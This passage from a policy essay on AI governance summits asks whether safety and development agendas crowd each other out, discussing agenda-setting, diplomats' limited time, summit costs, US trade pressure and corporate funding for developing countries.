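The agenda only partly explains the difference. Britain wanted a small meeting, and later hosts could invite countries that had complained about missing the first. A government can also hold a broad summit on safety, as Barbados did. But British priorities clearly shaped Bletchley. A minister told the UK Parliament that the government had spent the months before the summit gathering views from hundreds of UK stakeholders and encouraging frontier labs to publish their safety policies. This fits Okolo and Raji's complaint about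 who sets agendas.

Most governments had little say over the wording in New Delhi either, even though the host was a developing country and the subject was access. The number of countries was still blank in the nearly final draft from the Council of the EU, so India had settled most of the wording before it knew who would sign. Governments can end up signing text they didn't write, whatever the subject.

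A government that helps write an agreement may still not want to join it. Okolo and Raji found that none of the five Latin American countries that helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI treaty had signed it by July 2025.

Displacement seems most plausible for diplomats' time, which really is in short supply. November 2026 alone brought the meetings in Paris, Antalya, Geneva and Bridgetown. Suppose that a small foreign ministry has two officials for technology, who together work 440 days a year. If each international forum on AI takes 15 days of preparation, travel and reporting, ten of them take

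10 × 15 ÷ 440 ≈ 34 per cent

of everything the two can do. A new safety forum would leave less time for negotiating a loan or a cable connection, but so would a new forum on access. The UN dialogue, India's voluntary platforms and China's new organisation all need staff too. No public records show how delegations divide their time, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Visas and costs can be barriers to participation whatever is on the agenda. The next summit in the series will take place in 2027 in Geneva, one of the most expensive cities in the world, so Alanoca and Okolo want the organisers to help participants with both. They also want civil society groups to help design the programme.

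### When safety and development lose together

Safety and development priorities have more often lost ground together than crowded each other out. Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk* (2026), an essay on the politics of AI governance, describes how the safety debate shrank at each summit after Bletchley while rich countries cut development aid.

The essay blames commercial and geopolitical competition for both. After the Paris summit, the US government threatened tariffs against countries that regulated American technology companies. It later pressured Brazil over its social media rules and public payment system, and India over digital taxes and data regulation. This pressure affects the rights and revenue that developing countries want to protect, as well as any safety rules they might write. Bot Populi is a strongly partisan critic of the industry, but the order of events it describes is mostly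 public record.

Alanoca and Okolo describe a similar pattern at the summits. Sessions on solidarity and social impact were never central, even at Bletchley, and as safety received less attention, the focus shifted to innovation and national AI champions.

Public money is short, and companies have begun to offer their own. Bot Populi lists a $50 million fund from OpenAI and grants, tools or infrastructure from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and others. This support can help a clinic or a school, but a government that depends on it will find it harder to demand safety tests from the companies that provide it. A lack of public money for development may therefore weaken safety too.

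Some campaigners now demand both AI safety and support for development. One essay calls for a precautionary approach to AI with clear accountability, along with a concrete way to support countries of the South. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* reports an appeal to stop frontier AI, which goes much further than anything governments have signed.

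A delegation should resist new testing duties if safety work takes money from development. If neither safety nor development has a budget, it could accept the duties on condition that donors pay to train and employ testers in its own country.
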